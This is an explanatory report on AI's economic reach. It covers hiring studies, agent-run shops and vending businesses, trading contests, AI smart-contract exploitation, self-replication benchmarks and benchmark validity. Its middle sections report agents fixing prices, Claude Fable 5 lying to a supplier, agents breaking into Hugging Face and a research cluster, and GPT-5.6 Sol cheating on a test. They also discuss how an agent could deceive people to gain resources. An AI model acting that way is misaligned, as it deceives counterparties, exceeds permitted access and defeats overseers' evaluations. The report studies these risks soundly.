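If a company doubles its output like this with the same staff, AI may have automated some of the work even though nobody has lost a job.

But AI has clearly taken over tasks that people used to do. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI, and software did much of the reviewing. Engineers still decided what to build and were responsible for the result.

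Whether automating tasks reduces employment depends on how much more of the product people want:

staff needed = output wanted / output per person

If AI doubles each engineer's output, a company that wants twice as much software needs as many engineers as before, while one that wants only 50% more needs three quarters as many. The AI does the same tasks in both cases, so the number of employees is a poor measure of how much a company has automated.

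Whether AI replaced anyone also depends on what the company would have done without it. If the company would have hired more engineers to produce the extra software, AI replaced people who never joined, and layoff counts would not include them. If it would have decided that the extra software wasn't worth the added salaries, AI replaced nobody.

### Hiring

Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, looked for these missing hires at 5,414 multinational companies that already stored their code on GitHub, which sells the coding assistant Copilot. The companies reviewed their GitHub contracts on dates fixed before Copilot existed, and buying Copilot was easier during a review. Companies with early reviews therefore tended to adopt it sooner, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

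At companies that adopted Copilot because of a review, it had reduced technical hiring by an estimated 29% a year after the review. This would cut a typical company's technical hires from about 55 to 39 a quarter. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, while hiring of experienced ones didn't change. The companies didn't lose or dismiss more people, and their total technical staff stayed about the same.

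This is the strongest evidence that AI has reduced demand for some workers, but AI explains only part of the slump in technology hiring. The monthly hiring rate also fell at companies that never adopted Copilot, from 2.7% to 1.8% between 2022 and 2024. Some of the junior engineers may also have found work elsewhere, so the effect on the whole economy could be smaller.

Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers and programmers, to official records up to December 2024. It found that using chatbots made no measurable difference to earnings or hours, and it ruled out average effects larger than 2%. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks at work. Young people's employment fell in the occupations most exposed to AI, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged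 chatbots than at others.

Raymond and Dillon's American study covers companies that bought a coding assistant for most of their programmers, which is a bigger change than encouraging staff to use a chatbot, as the Danish workplaces did. The American data also run six months longer, to mid-2025. For programmers, the American result deserves more weight because comparing companies by contract date is closer to random assignment than comparing workplaces that made different choices. The Danish study is better evidence about office work in general, but neither study covers the agents that companies use now.

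### Young workers

If AI leads companies to hire fewer beginners, employment should fall first among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, examined the payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

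About half of this gap comes from growth in other occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. The gap arose mainly because companies hired fewer young people. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of economy-wide job losses.

Critics have blamed the gap on interest rates, overhiring by technology companies and remote work, according to Fortune (2026). But the gap remains when technology companies are left out, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. It does shrink after adjusting for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused it. Raymond and Dillon found the same pattern of fewer junior hires and no extra departures using a method better suited to identifying causes, which makes it more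 likely that AI caused some of the gap.

Later studies disagree about how far the problem extends. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau paper, reports that new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because they moved to lower-paying industries. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, compared with either earlier summers or older graduates.

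Both could be right, because an average for all graduates can hide a serious problem in a few subjects, and a computer scientist who takes a job in a shop isn't unemployed. AI use doesn't always reduce young people's employment, though. Norwegian SciTech News (2026) reports that researchers found no displacement of young job seekers in Norway, where 35% of workers used generative AI at work in 2025, the highest share in Europe.

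### The national figures

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. That is low by historical standards, so AI has not yet caused mass unemployment. But the rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and it doesn't change when someone moves to a worse job. Spending on AI also creates jobs. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 above trend. Most of that work will end when the buildings are finished.

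Goldman also counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, a tiny share of the more than 1.5 million people American employers typically lay off or dismiss each month. The count leaves out hiring freezes and jobs that companies don't refill, which the studies above suggest are the main ways companies adjust. It may also include layoffs that would have happened anyway, since investors may prefer AI to falling sales as an explanation.

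Monthly counts of job cuts blamed on AI are a poor measure of what AI can do. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 planned job cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. AI models improved over those five months, while the cuts attributed to them fell by 97%. More layoffs may come later. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that companies have historically delayed layoffs from automation until recessions.

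Productivity growth, the rise in output per hour worked, ought to be a better measure, because it would include a company that doubled its output without dismissing anyone. But AI's effect on it is hard to separate from other causes. If AI made a quarter of all working hours 10% more productive over three years, national productivity would rise by an extra 2.5%, or about 0.8 percentage points a year. That would be a large gain for an economy whose productivity has grown by about 2% a year over the long run, but recessions and recoveries can change the annual figure by as much. Even a clear acceleration could therefore have causes other than AI. AI could also be useful while growth is weak, because companies may spend years reorganising before they benefit.

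AI companies' revenue is a more direct measure of usefulness, since customers who keep paying have usually learned how much checking and fixing the AI's work needs. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls revenue the hardest measure to game. He calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing fast enough to multiply eightfold in a year. Anthropic's revenue roughly tripled in three months, a pace Todd thought it couldn't sustain because there weren't enough chips.

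Revenue can be higher or lower than the value of the work AI does. Competition from cheap open-weight models keeps prices down, so the work may be worth far more than customers pay for it. But some companies buy AI because they hope it will become useful, or because they are afraid of falling behind. Total revenue also combines spending by businesses that have automated important work with spending by people who want a chatbot to talk to. The money goes to the companies that own the models, so it doesn't show that an AI could find customers and earn money on its own.

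## Money-making and resource acquisition by autonomous agents

Autonomous resource acquisition means an AI agent gains money, computing power or accounts and keeps control of them. An agent that earns $10,000 for a company has not acquired resources in this sense if the company can withdraw the money, cancel the agent's bank card or switch the agent off. In nearly every experiment so far, an owner has supplied the capital, accounts and legal standing and kept whatever the agent earned.

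These experiments still matter because an agent that can't make a profit with an owner's help is unlikely to make one without it. To run a business, an agent must negotiate and finish individual jobs, but it must also remember what it has ordered, notice what sells and avoid running out of money.

### Vending-Bench

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents, built a simulated vending-machine business to see whether models could run it for months at a time. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the first version. The agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2. It looks for products, emails wholesalers, sets prices and tells a helper program to fill the machine. Another AI model writes the wholesalers' replies, using information about real companies. A formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the variety of products, the weather and the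 day of the week. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

The score is the agent's net worth, which counts unsold stock at its wholesale price. Each model had five runs.

| Player | Average final net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| One person | $844 | (one run only) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
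| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

The person played for five hours without preparation and got through 67 simulated days. Claude's runs averaged about 120 days, and it also earned more per day than the person did. But only one of its runs ended with more than $500 in cash. In its most successful run, it kept ordering products when it already had plenty in storage.

Every decision in the game is easy, and most of the failures began with a small mistake. An agent would read that a delivery was due on a certain day, try to stock the machine that morning, and find that the goods hadn't come. A person would have checked again later, but some agents decided that the business had failed. In one run, Claude announced that it had closed the business, then tried to report the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. A smaller Claude model wrongly concluded that a supplier had cheated it and gave him one second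 to refund the money. Backlund and Petersson found little connection between when an agent's memory filled up and when it stopped selling, so running out of memory wasn't the main cause of the failures.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the harder version that followed, which lasts a simulated year, scores only cash, and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Gemini 3 Pro led in November 2025 with an average of about $5,500. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026, and Claude Opus 5 reached $11,182 in July, according to TechFeed. The record doubled in eight months, and several stronger models have come out since.

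Andon Labs, which designed the game, calculates that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, so Opus 5 made about 18% of that. Epoch AI treats the $63,000 as what a skilled person could earn, but no one has published a human score for this version. Someone new to the game might earn much less, since the only human player of the first version did much worse than Claude. Models therefore have a lot of room to improve, but the calculation doesn't show that they are worse than people.

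In a competitive version called the Arena, several agents run rival machines and can email one another. GPT-5.6 Sol won a round in July with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with $7,000 and the open-weight model Kimi K3 with $3,200. The agents also tried to fix prices. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes Claude Fable 5 lying to a supplier about a rival offer and planning to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Price-fixing is illegal in most countries, so a real owner could be prosecuted for some of the ways agents make money in these contests.

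Other researchers have built similar tests of online shops and supermarkets. *AutoVend* (2026), which extends the idea to several sites, lists at least five. All of these tests supply customers who want to buy something, but real businesses have had more trouble with finding customers than with deliveries.

### Project Vend

In early 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 3.7, which they called Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In about a month its net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800. According to Anthropic, Claudius was good at finding suppliers but ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It gave a discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. Andon Labs' staff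 restocked the fridge and acted as the wholesaler.

The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and added machines in New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Revenue was still small. One message put it at $2,649 for the quarter so far, against a target of $15,000. Better models helped, and so did a rule requiring Claudius to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second agent, acting as chief executive, was much less useful. It approved requests to be lenient with customers about eight times as often as it refused them, probably because it ran on the same model and had the same weaknesses.

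Most of the remaining problems came from people trying to trick the agents. Claudius was ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee pointed out that American law bans such contracts. It accepted an employee's unsupported claim about how colleagues had voted on a name for the chief executive, then announced that another employee had won the job, and the organisers had to take back control. When journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* tested a similar set-up with $1,000, the agents bought a PlayStation, wine and a live fish, according to Futurism, and lost all the money.

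People also made every purchase, because Anthropic never let Claudius pay for anything by itself. By summer 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of various companies. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), agents made all the business decisions there, but for a fee they could ask Andon Labs' staff to help with ordering and physical tasks such as restocking.

### A shop and a café

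Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco and gave Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a bank card, $100,000 and instructions to open a shop and make a profit. Luna chose the name, stock, prices and staff. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that by August the shop had made sales but no profit.

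Accounts of Luna's losses differ. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reports a loss of $62,000 after four months, while Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter who found in September that $60,000 was left. The Hustle may have confused the money lost with the money remaining. Five months' rent at $7,500 a month would explain most of a $40,000 loss, but sales were also far below the cost of running the model, so Luna would have lost money even without paying rent.

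Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers and listed them as merchandise, and it often reordered products that hadn't sold. It also forgot its own attendance policy. After one worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, Andon Labs told Luna to look up the policy and consider whether to keep the worker. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. A sales assistant told a reporter that it was almost as if he ran the shop and the AI had a checklist.

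The second business is a café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona that uses Google's Gemini. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet access, advertised for staff, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account that Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested cooking them in an oven, where they would probably have exploded. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames the repeated orders on Mona's limited memory, because earlier purchases drop out of the text the model can read at once.

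The café took in about $5,700 in its first month, or roughly $200 a day. Less than $5,000 remained of a budget of more than $21,000, although much of the spending was on one-off setup costs, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that by November the café usually had fewer than ten purchases a day, and that on many days the model cost at least as much to run as the café took in sales. The early customers probably came partly out of curiosity.

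New shops and cafés often fail under human managers too, and nobody gave a person the same lease and budget for comparison. Luna's model was also well behind the best ones by August. Still, ten customers a day is very few for a café in a capital city. Mona handled forms and suppliers competently but hasn't worked out what would make people come back. A better memory would prevent the surplus gloves, but it might not bring in customers.

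### Trading

An agent can trade without customers, staff or premises. In October 2025 the research company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency in a contest called Alpha Arena. After 17 days, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max had gained 22% and a DeepSeek model 5%. The other four, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had lost between 31% and 63%. In a second contest, which used American shares and lasted two weeks, only an unreleased version of Grok made a profit overall, averaging about 12%.

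Neither winner had time to show that it was skilled. Suppose a trader has no skill, and its account typically rises or falls by 5% a day, which is plausible for cryptocurrency bets made with borrowed money. Gains and losses partly cancel out, so the typical change over 17 days is

5% × √17 ≈ 21%

A gain of 22% or more is then slightly over one standard deviation above zero, and would happen by luck about 14% of the time. With six such traders trading independently, the chance that at least one would do this well is

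1 − (1 − 0.14)⁶ ≈ 60%

The six models traded the same few currencies, so their results weren't independent and the true chance would be somewhat lower, but still far too high for the winner's profit to count as evidence of skill.

Showing skill takes much longer. If a trader beats the market by an average of μ a year, and its results relative to the market vary by σ from year to year, its lead is about two standard errors from zero after

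years needed = (2σ/μ)²

A trader who beat the market by an average of 20% a year, with a standard deviation of 20%, would need four years of results to show, by the usual statistical standard, that this was skill rather than luck. AI companies replace their models every few months, so no model is likely to trade for that long. A strategy that makes thousands of small, unrelated bets could provide enough evidence sooner.

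Prediction markets offer many separate bets, in the form of contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, such as a candidate winning an election. An agent that knows the true chance is exactly 70% can expect no profit from a contract that costs 70 cents. To make money, it has to be more accurate than the market by enough to cover the fees. In the Prediction Arena test, six frontier models each started with $10,000 and traded for 57 days in early 2026. All six lost between 16% and 31% on the Kalshi exchange, while their average loss on Polymarket, another exchange, was only about 1%. These models are now old, and forecasting has improved, but a model could match superforecasters and still lose money in a market that is equally accurate.

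### Smart contracts and self-replication

An AI agent could also get money by stealing it, which requires neither customers nor a better forecast than the market's. Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer cryptocurrency automatically, so a flaw in one can let an attacker take the money. In December 2025, Anthropic researchers published a test of AI models on simulated copies of 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten models between them exploited 207 contracts, which had held a total of $550 million.

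That total overstates what the models could have stolen, because they might have read about many of the attacks in training. For contracts that attackers exploited only after the models' training data ended, the total was $4.6 million. The researchers also tested agents in simulation on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, and the agents found two new flaws worth $3,694. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, so a thief would have made a $218 profit. But the profit could grow quickly, because models have become much better at finding flaws and cheaper for the same level of skill. Defenders can run the same search before they put money into a contract.

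AISI's RepliBench (2025) tests whether agents could also keep themselves running. It covers four stages: getting money and computing power, obtaining a copy of the model, installing the copy on new machines, and keeping it running. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 types of task, and on the hardest versions of 9. Models could rent servers, but struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would last. AISI later reported that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

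Completing separate tasks is much easier than completing the whole process. An agent with an independent 60% chance of success at each of the four stages would complete all four only 13% of the time. The tests are also easier than real life because they allow ten attempts, whereas a bank that rejects a false identity may block the next application.

Agents have already gained computing power that nobody meant them to have. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also got administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. They didn't keep that access, and a company that finds an intruder in its cluster can shut the machines down.

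### What still depends on people

The evidence suggests that AI agents are getting better at business, especially in simulations, but not that they have independent economic standing, meaning the ability to own property, make contracts and defend their interests without an owner. The agents in the real businesses relied on Andon Labs for that standing.

Banks and many companies that rent out computing power have to know who their customers are. In Sweden, people prove their identity to banks and public authorities with an electronic ID that requires a national identity number, which Mona can't have. Luna's page about itself, *On Running a Real Business*, says that Luna can't create accounts on some websites even with permission. Luna's bank card belongs to Andon Labs, which can cancel it at any time.

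Contracts also depend on people. Parties to a contract usually trust each other partly because they can hold someone responsible and partly because each has a reputation to protect. Andon Labs signed the San Francisco lease and legally employs the staff, so the landlord and workers can demand payment from the company if its agent Luna runs out of money. Without an owner behind it, Luna would probably have to pay for everything in advance.

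An agent's need for an owner is clearest when something goes wrong. An agent acting alone could not, in its own name, ask a bank to reverse a fraudulent payment, call the police or sue, as a company can. Project Vend's agents needed people to rescue them from practical jokes.

Cryptocurrency weakens some of these barriers. Anyone who has a digital wallet's secret key controls the money in it, and the system doesn't check whether the owner is a person. Some companies accept cryptocurrency as payment for computing power. Criminals already hold large sums this way without any legal protection, so an agent might not need legal standing to become rich. But blockchains record transactions publicly, many exchanges check identities before they convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and the issuers of some digital currencies can freeze stolen funds.

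An agent could also use payment or deception to get a person to open a bank account or run a company for it. One willing partner could solve most of the problems with identity, banking and contracts. But that person could keep the money, and the agent couldn't sue. The agent could encourage honesty by offering larger payments later, as criminals do with their accomplices, but it would first have to choose the right person. Claudius, which accepted a colleague's story about a vote without any evidence, would have been a poor judge, and no published experiment has tested whether the strongest models of late 2026 would judge people better.

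## Uneven ability across skills

An AI system has a jagged profile if it is far above human level on some tasks and below it on others that people find no harder. A system half as good as people at everything would have an even profile. GPT-6 Astra solves nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems, but when Epoch AI had it run a small experiment, it mistook the effect of its own setup error for a discovery. The term comes from a 2023 study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which GPT-4 improved management consultants' work on many tasks but made it worse on another that seemed about as hard.

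Ability can vary between fields, as when a model is excellent at mathematics and poor at running a shop. It can also vary between tasks in one field, as when GPT-5 always solved some two-hour programming tasks and never solved others. Finally, a model can answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. Users can avoid weak fields and test for weak tasks. Inconsistency is harder to handle because passing a test doesn't guarantee that the model will succeed next time.

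### The profile in 2025

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared fields by estimating time horizons from nine existing benchmarks. Only overall scores were available for many of these, so METR assumed that success falls with task length about as steeply as in its own tests, then calculated the horizon that would produce each score.

In science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. In computer use, where an agent clicks through websites and ordinary programs, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast. A horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind, or 23 months at one doubling every four months, which fits METR's description of computer use as about two years behind.

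If two skills improve at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same, but the weaker one still reaches human level eventually. Self-driving was improving much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year for Tesla's system, compared with three a year for a skill that doubles every four months. At those rates, the ratio between the two would grow about fivefold each year.

These estimates are rough. In one computer-use benchmark, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures examined, so poor tools may explain part of the gap. The benchmarks also leave out most of the skills needed in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the US.

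*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared models with a well-educated adult on ten mental abilities taken from a leading theory of human intelligence. Each ability is worth up to ten points, so the total is a percentage.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
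| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Recalling knowledge accurately and fluently | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The table shows where models fall short of people but not where they exceed them. A model that could prove new theorems would get the same ten points for mathematics as one that had only mastered calculus.

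GPT-5's zero for long-term memory means it couldn't keep learning from experience. Users get around this by giving a model a huge amount of text to read at once. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such workarounds create an illusion of general ability and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Agents have since finished programming tasks that take a person a working week, so the workarounds are more effective than this argument suggests. But they don't always work, as the surplus gloves at Andon Labs' café showed.

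### Which weak points have closed

The fastest improvement was on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold.

Computer use has also improved a great deal. Epoch AI reported that people completed about 73% of the tasks on the original OSWorld benchmark, typically in under two minutes, while the best systems at the time completed a little over 40%. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the newer OSWorld 2.0, taking about 40 minutes per task. The new tasks are evidently much longer, so the scores aren't comparable, but systems can now complete computer tasks that take longer than a minute or two.

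Vision has improved unevenly. *FlowBench* (2026) tests judgments about where objects are in a scene, such as how many are within a certain distance of another. It reports that GPT-6 Astra answered 86% of these distance questions correctly, compared with 71% for people, although people and models answered different subsets. Models are much worse at counting. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), which covers 21 visual abilities, every model tested failed on 62% of the counting questions.

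*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found an even larger gap in July, using tasks that require looking at a picture repeatedly, such as counting its separate regions. Three people averaged 96%, while GPT-5.5 scored 11% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Both models are now out of date, and given what happened with ARC-AGI-3, the gap may no longer be as large.

### Ceiling and floor

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do easy things every time. The exam has 544 questions, in 136 families of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept a starting question only if people could solve it without expertise and at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries.

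The five best of the 18 models tested answered every question correctly at least once in several tries. On a single try, they answered 96 to 98% correctly. They averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

Independent errors would account for most of that drop. If a model has an independent 97% chance of being right on each try, it will be right four times in a row only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. The exam also overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers selected questions that a model had already gotten wrong. People make careless mistakes too, so the human baseline is probably below 100%.

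Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. That share depends partly on how many questions involve pictures, but Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. If a model misreads a picture, more reasoning based on that misreading won't correct the mistake.

Whether a model's best or worst performance matters more depends on whether someone can check the result. A mathematician using Lean can run a model until one proof passes, and so benefits from the model's best work. When an agent sends payments that no one checks, its worst mistakes matter more because no one catches them.

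### One general ability or many?

There is also good evidence that AI ability is fairly uniform, in the sense that a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 which found that a wide range of abilities rise closely with the computing power used in training. The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score, relies on this pattern. It gives each model a single capability number C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and predicts

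score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. C is the same whether the benchmark tests chemistry or programming. Epoch AI puts GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150 and Claude Fable 5, released the following June, at 162. Over those ten months models improved at nearly everything this index could be expected to cover, and at hacking and freelance work as well.

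A single number can predict models' scores well even if every model is extremely jagged, because a general factor describes how models differ from one another, while jaggedness describes how they differ from people. For example, three generations of models might have programming horizons of 10, 40 and 160 minutes, and computer-use horizons 50 times shorter, at 12, 48 and 192 seconds. Each horizon could be calculated exactly from the other, so one factor would explain all the differences between the models. Yet every model would be far worse at computer use than at programming.

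Models seem to share many of their weaknesses. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 models on intuitive visual tasks. When at least five models failed a task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason.

Frontier models also have individual strengths, but these are smaller than the weaknesses they share. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index and 164 on its software index. If both use the same scale as the overall index, which rose by about 1.2 points a month between GPT-5 and Fable 5, the 6-point difference equals about five months of progress. By comparison, computer use was about two years behind in 2025. Waiting for the next generation therefore usually does more to fix a weakness than choosing a different frontier model.

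The general factor may be partly an illusion, because comparing models from different years makes their skills look more closely connected than they are. Similarly, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged 4 to 14 because both increase with age, but the correlation would mostly disappear among children of the same age. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) compared a single index with several separate factors on frontier benchmarks, including economic ones. Tests based on how scores correlate and tests based on how well they predict other scores gave conflicting results.

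### Do models do best where a program can check the answer?

The leading explanation for AI's uneven abilities is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to good results. This is easy to do when a program can score each attempt, as with a proof or code with tests, and harder when the score depends on an expert's opinion or on what happens next year. METR similarly expects benchmarks to be easier than real work, because tasks that are easy to score are also easy to improve on through reinforcement learning.

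If this is right, models should be good at strategy in games with fixed rules and worse at politics. They should improve slowly at persuasion, because the only reliable check is whether real people change their minds. Research judgment should also improve slowly, since it can take years to find out whether a question was worth asking.

Models' research judgment is uneven. They choose experiments better than experts when each experiment quickly produces a score, but METR's researchers found none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful.

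Persuasion doesn't fit. Frontier models out-persuaded champion debaters, though partly by writing faster, and extra training on what persuades people barely helped commercial models.

Counting objects in pictures is another exception to the pattern that models do best at skills that are easy to check. Few skills are easier to check, because a computer can draw unlimited pictures of mugs with a known number in each. Strategy games also fit the pattern poorly. A program can score every run of *Slay the Spire*, yet models win far less often than top players at the hardest setting.

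A simpler explanation is that models are good at whatever people have written a lot about. Hendrycks and colleagues note that models' strongest areas draw on vast amounts of training data. This explains why models are good at persuasion, since the internet is full of arguments, and why they are bad at counting objects in images, since people rarely write down how many mugs are in a photograph. It explains less well why scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very quickly, since its puzzles are designed to be unfamiliar.

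The two explanations work better together. The amount of relevant text largely determines what a model can do without special training, and how easily results can be checked determines how quickly a company can fix a weakness once it tries. On this view, models are weak at counting and card games because companies haven't made these skills a priority, and they should improve quickly. Research judgment should take longer because it is harder to check. This view would be easier to test if companies published which tasks they train on.

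Checkable skills may also look stronger partly because they are easier to measure. METR warns that researchers may tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon.

### Two systems with the same average

Suppose a project has five stages, each needing a different skill, and fails if any stage fails. A system with even ability has a 60% chance of completing each stage. A system with uneven ability has a 95% chance at each of three stages, 10% at the fourth and 5% at the fifth, which also averages 60%.

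| | Even system | Jagged system |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 7.8% | 0.4% |
| With a person doing its two weakest stages | 17% | 69% |

The second row assumes that the person succeeds at each stage 90% of the time. The even system is about 18 times as likely to finish the project alone, but the jagged system is four times as likely to finish it with help.

An average hides this difference. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that Hendrycks and colleagues' equal weights let a system earn points for speed even if it can't remember anything. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that the total can mislead. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes averages that penalise imbalance. One of these, the geometric mean, is the fifth root of the five chances multiplied together. It gives the even system 60% and the jagged one 34%. But it would give GPT-5 zero because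 of its missing memory, however good its mathematics, so it is a poor guide to what people can do with the model's help.

An AI with uneven skills should therefore be more useful to a company or government with staff who can cover its weaknesses than to itself. Software such as a chess engine or a database program can also fill some gaps, but whoever arranges the help has to know where the gaps are. Some tasks are hard for the AI to hand over, such as deciding what the project should be, because the person who decides that is in charge.

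The same arithmetic means a jagged system's ability to work alone could rise suddenly. If developers raised its two weak skills to 60%, its average would rise from 60% to 81%, while its chance of finishing the project alone would rise from 0.4% to 31%, about 72 times as high.

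## From test scores to real-world leverage

By autumn 2026, frontier models could solve nearly all the problems in some of the hardest mathematics tests. On GDPval, experts judged the best model's work at least as good as an experienced professional's about three times out of four. These capabilities had not led to mass layoffs by November, when US unemployment was 4.0%. Some companies had hired fewer junior programmers, but most people were still doing the same jobs.

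Arguments about AI and power often go straight from a test score to real-world leverage. That step depends on five premises:

1. The score reflects the skill, not leaked answers or a tricked grader.
2. The tasks in the test resemble real ones.
3. The test compares the model with the right people.
4. The model is reliable enough to finish long chains of steps.
5. Skill is what was missing, not access, trust, legal permission, equipment, time or a way round opponents.

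If any of these is false, models can score very well while little changes outside the test, which could explain the missing automation.

### Leaked answers and tricked graders

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, gives models real problems from open-source projects and uses automatic tests to check whether their fixes work. The projects' own fixes are public, so a model may have been trained on the answers. Models also sometimes cheat, as METR found GPT-5.6 Sol doing.

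Flawed tests can also make scores too low. OpenAI has pointed out that automated tests taken from open-source projects may reject correct solutions, because programmers wrote them to check one particular change.

Leaks and cheating probably inflate some scores, but they explain little of the puzzle, because models have also solved problems that had no published answer to leak. For example, nobody had published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

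But AI agents don't always do so well when leaks are ruled out. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) describes a project that gives agents a few thousand dollars and a research question about machine learning. Human researchers have already written an unreleased paper on the question, so they can judge the agents' work and the agents can't copy theirs. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that in their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the agents' papers. The agents struggled there because of the kind of task, which the second premise covers.

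### Would a maintainer accept the code?

METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 code changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, 265 of which had passed the automatic tests. METR mixed in 47 human changes that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers didn't know which changes came from AI. They would have accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR treated a 68% acceptance rate as a perfect score.

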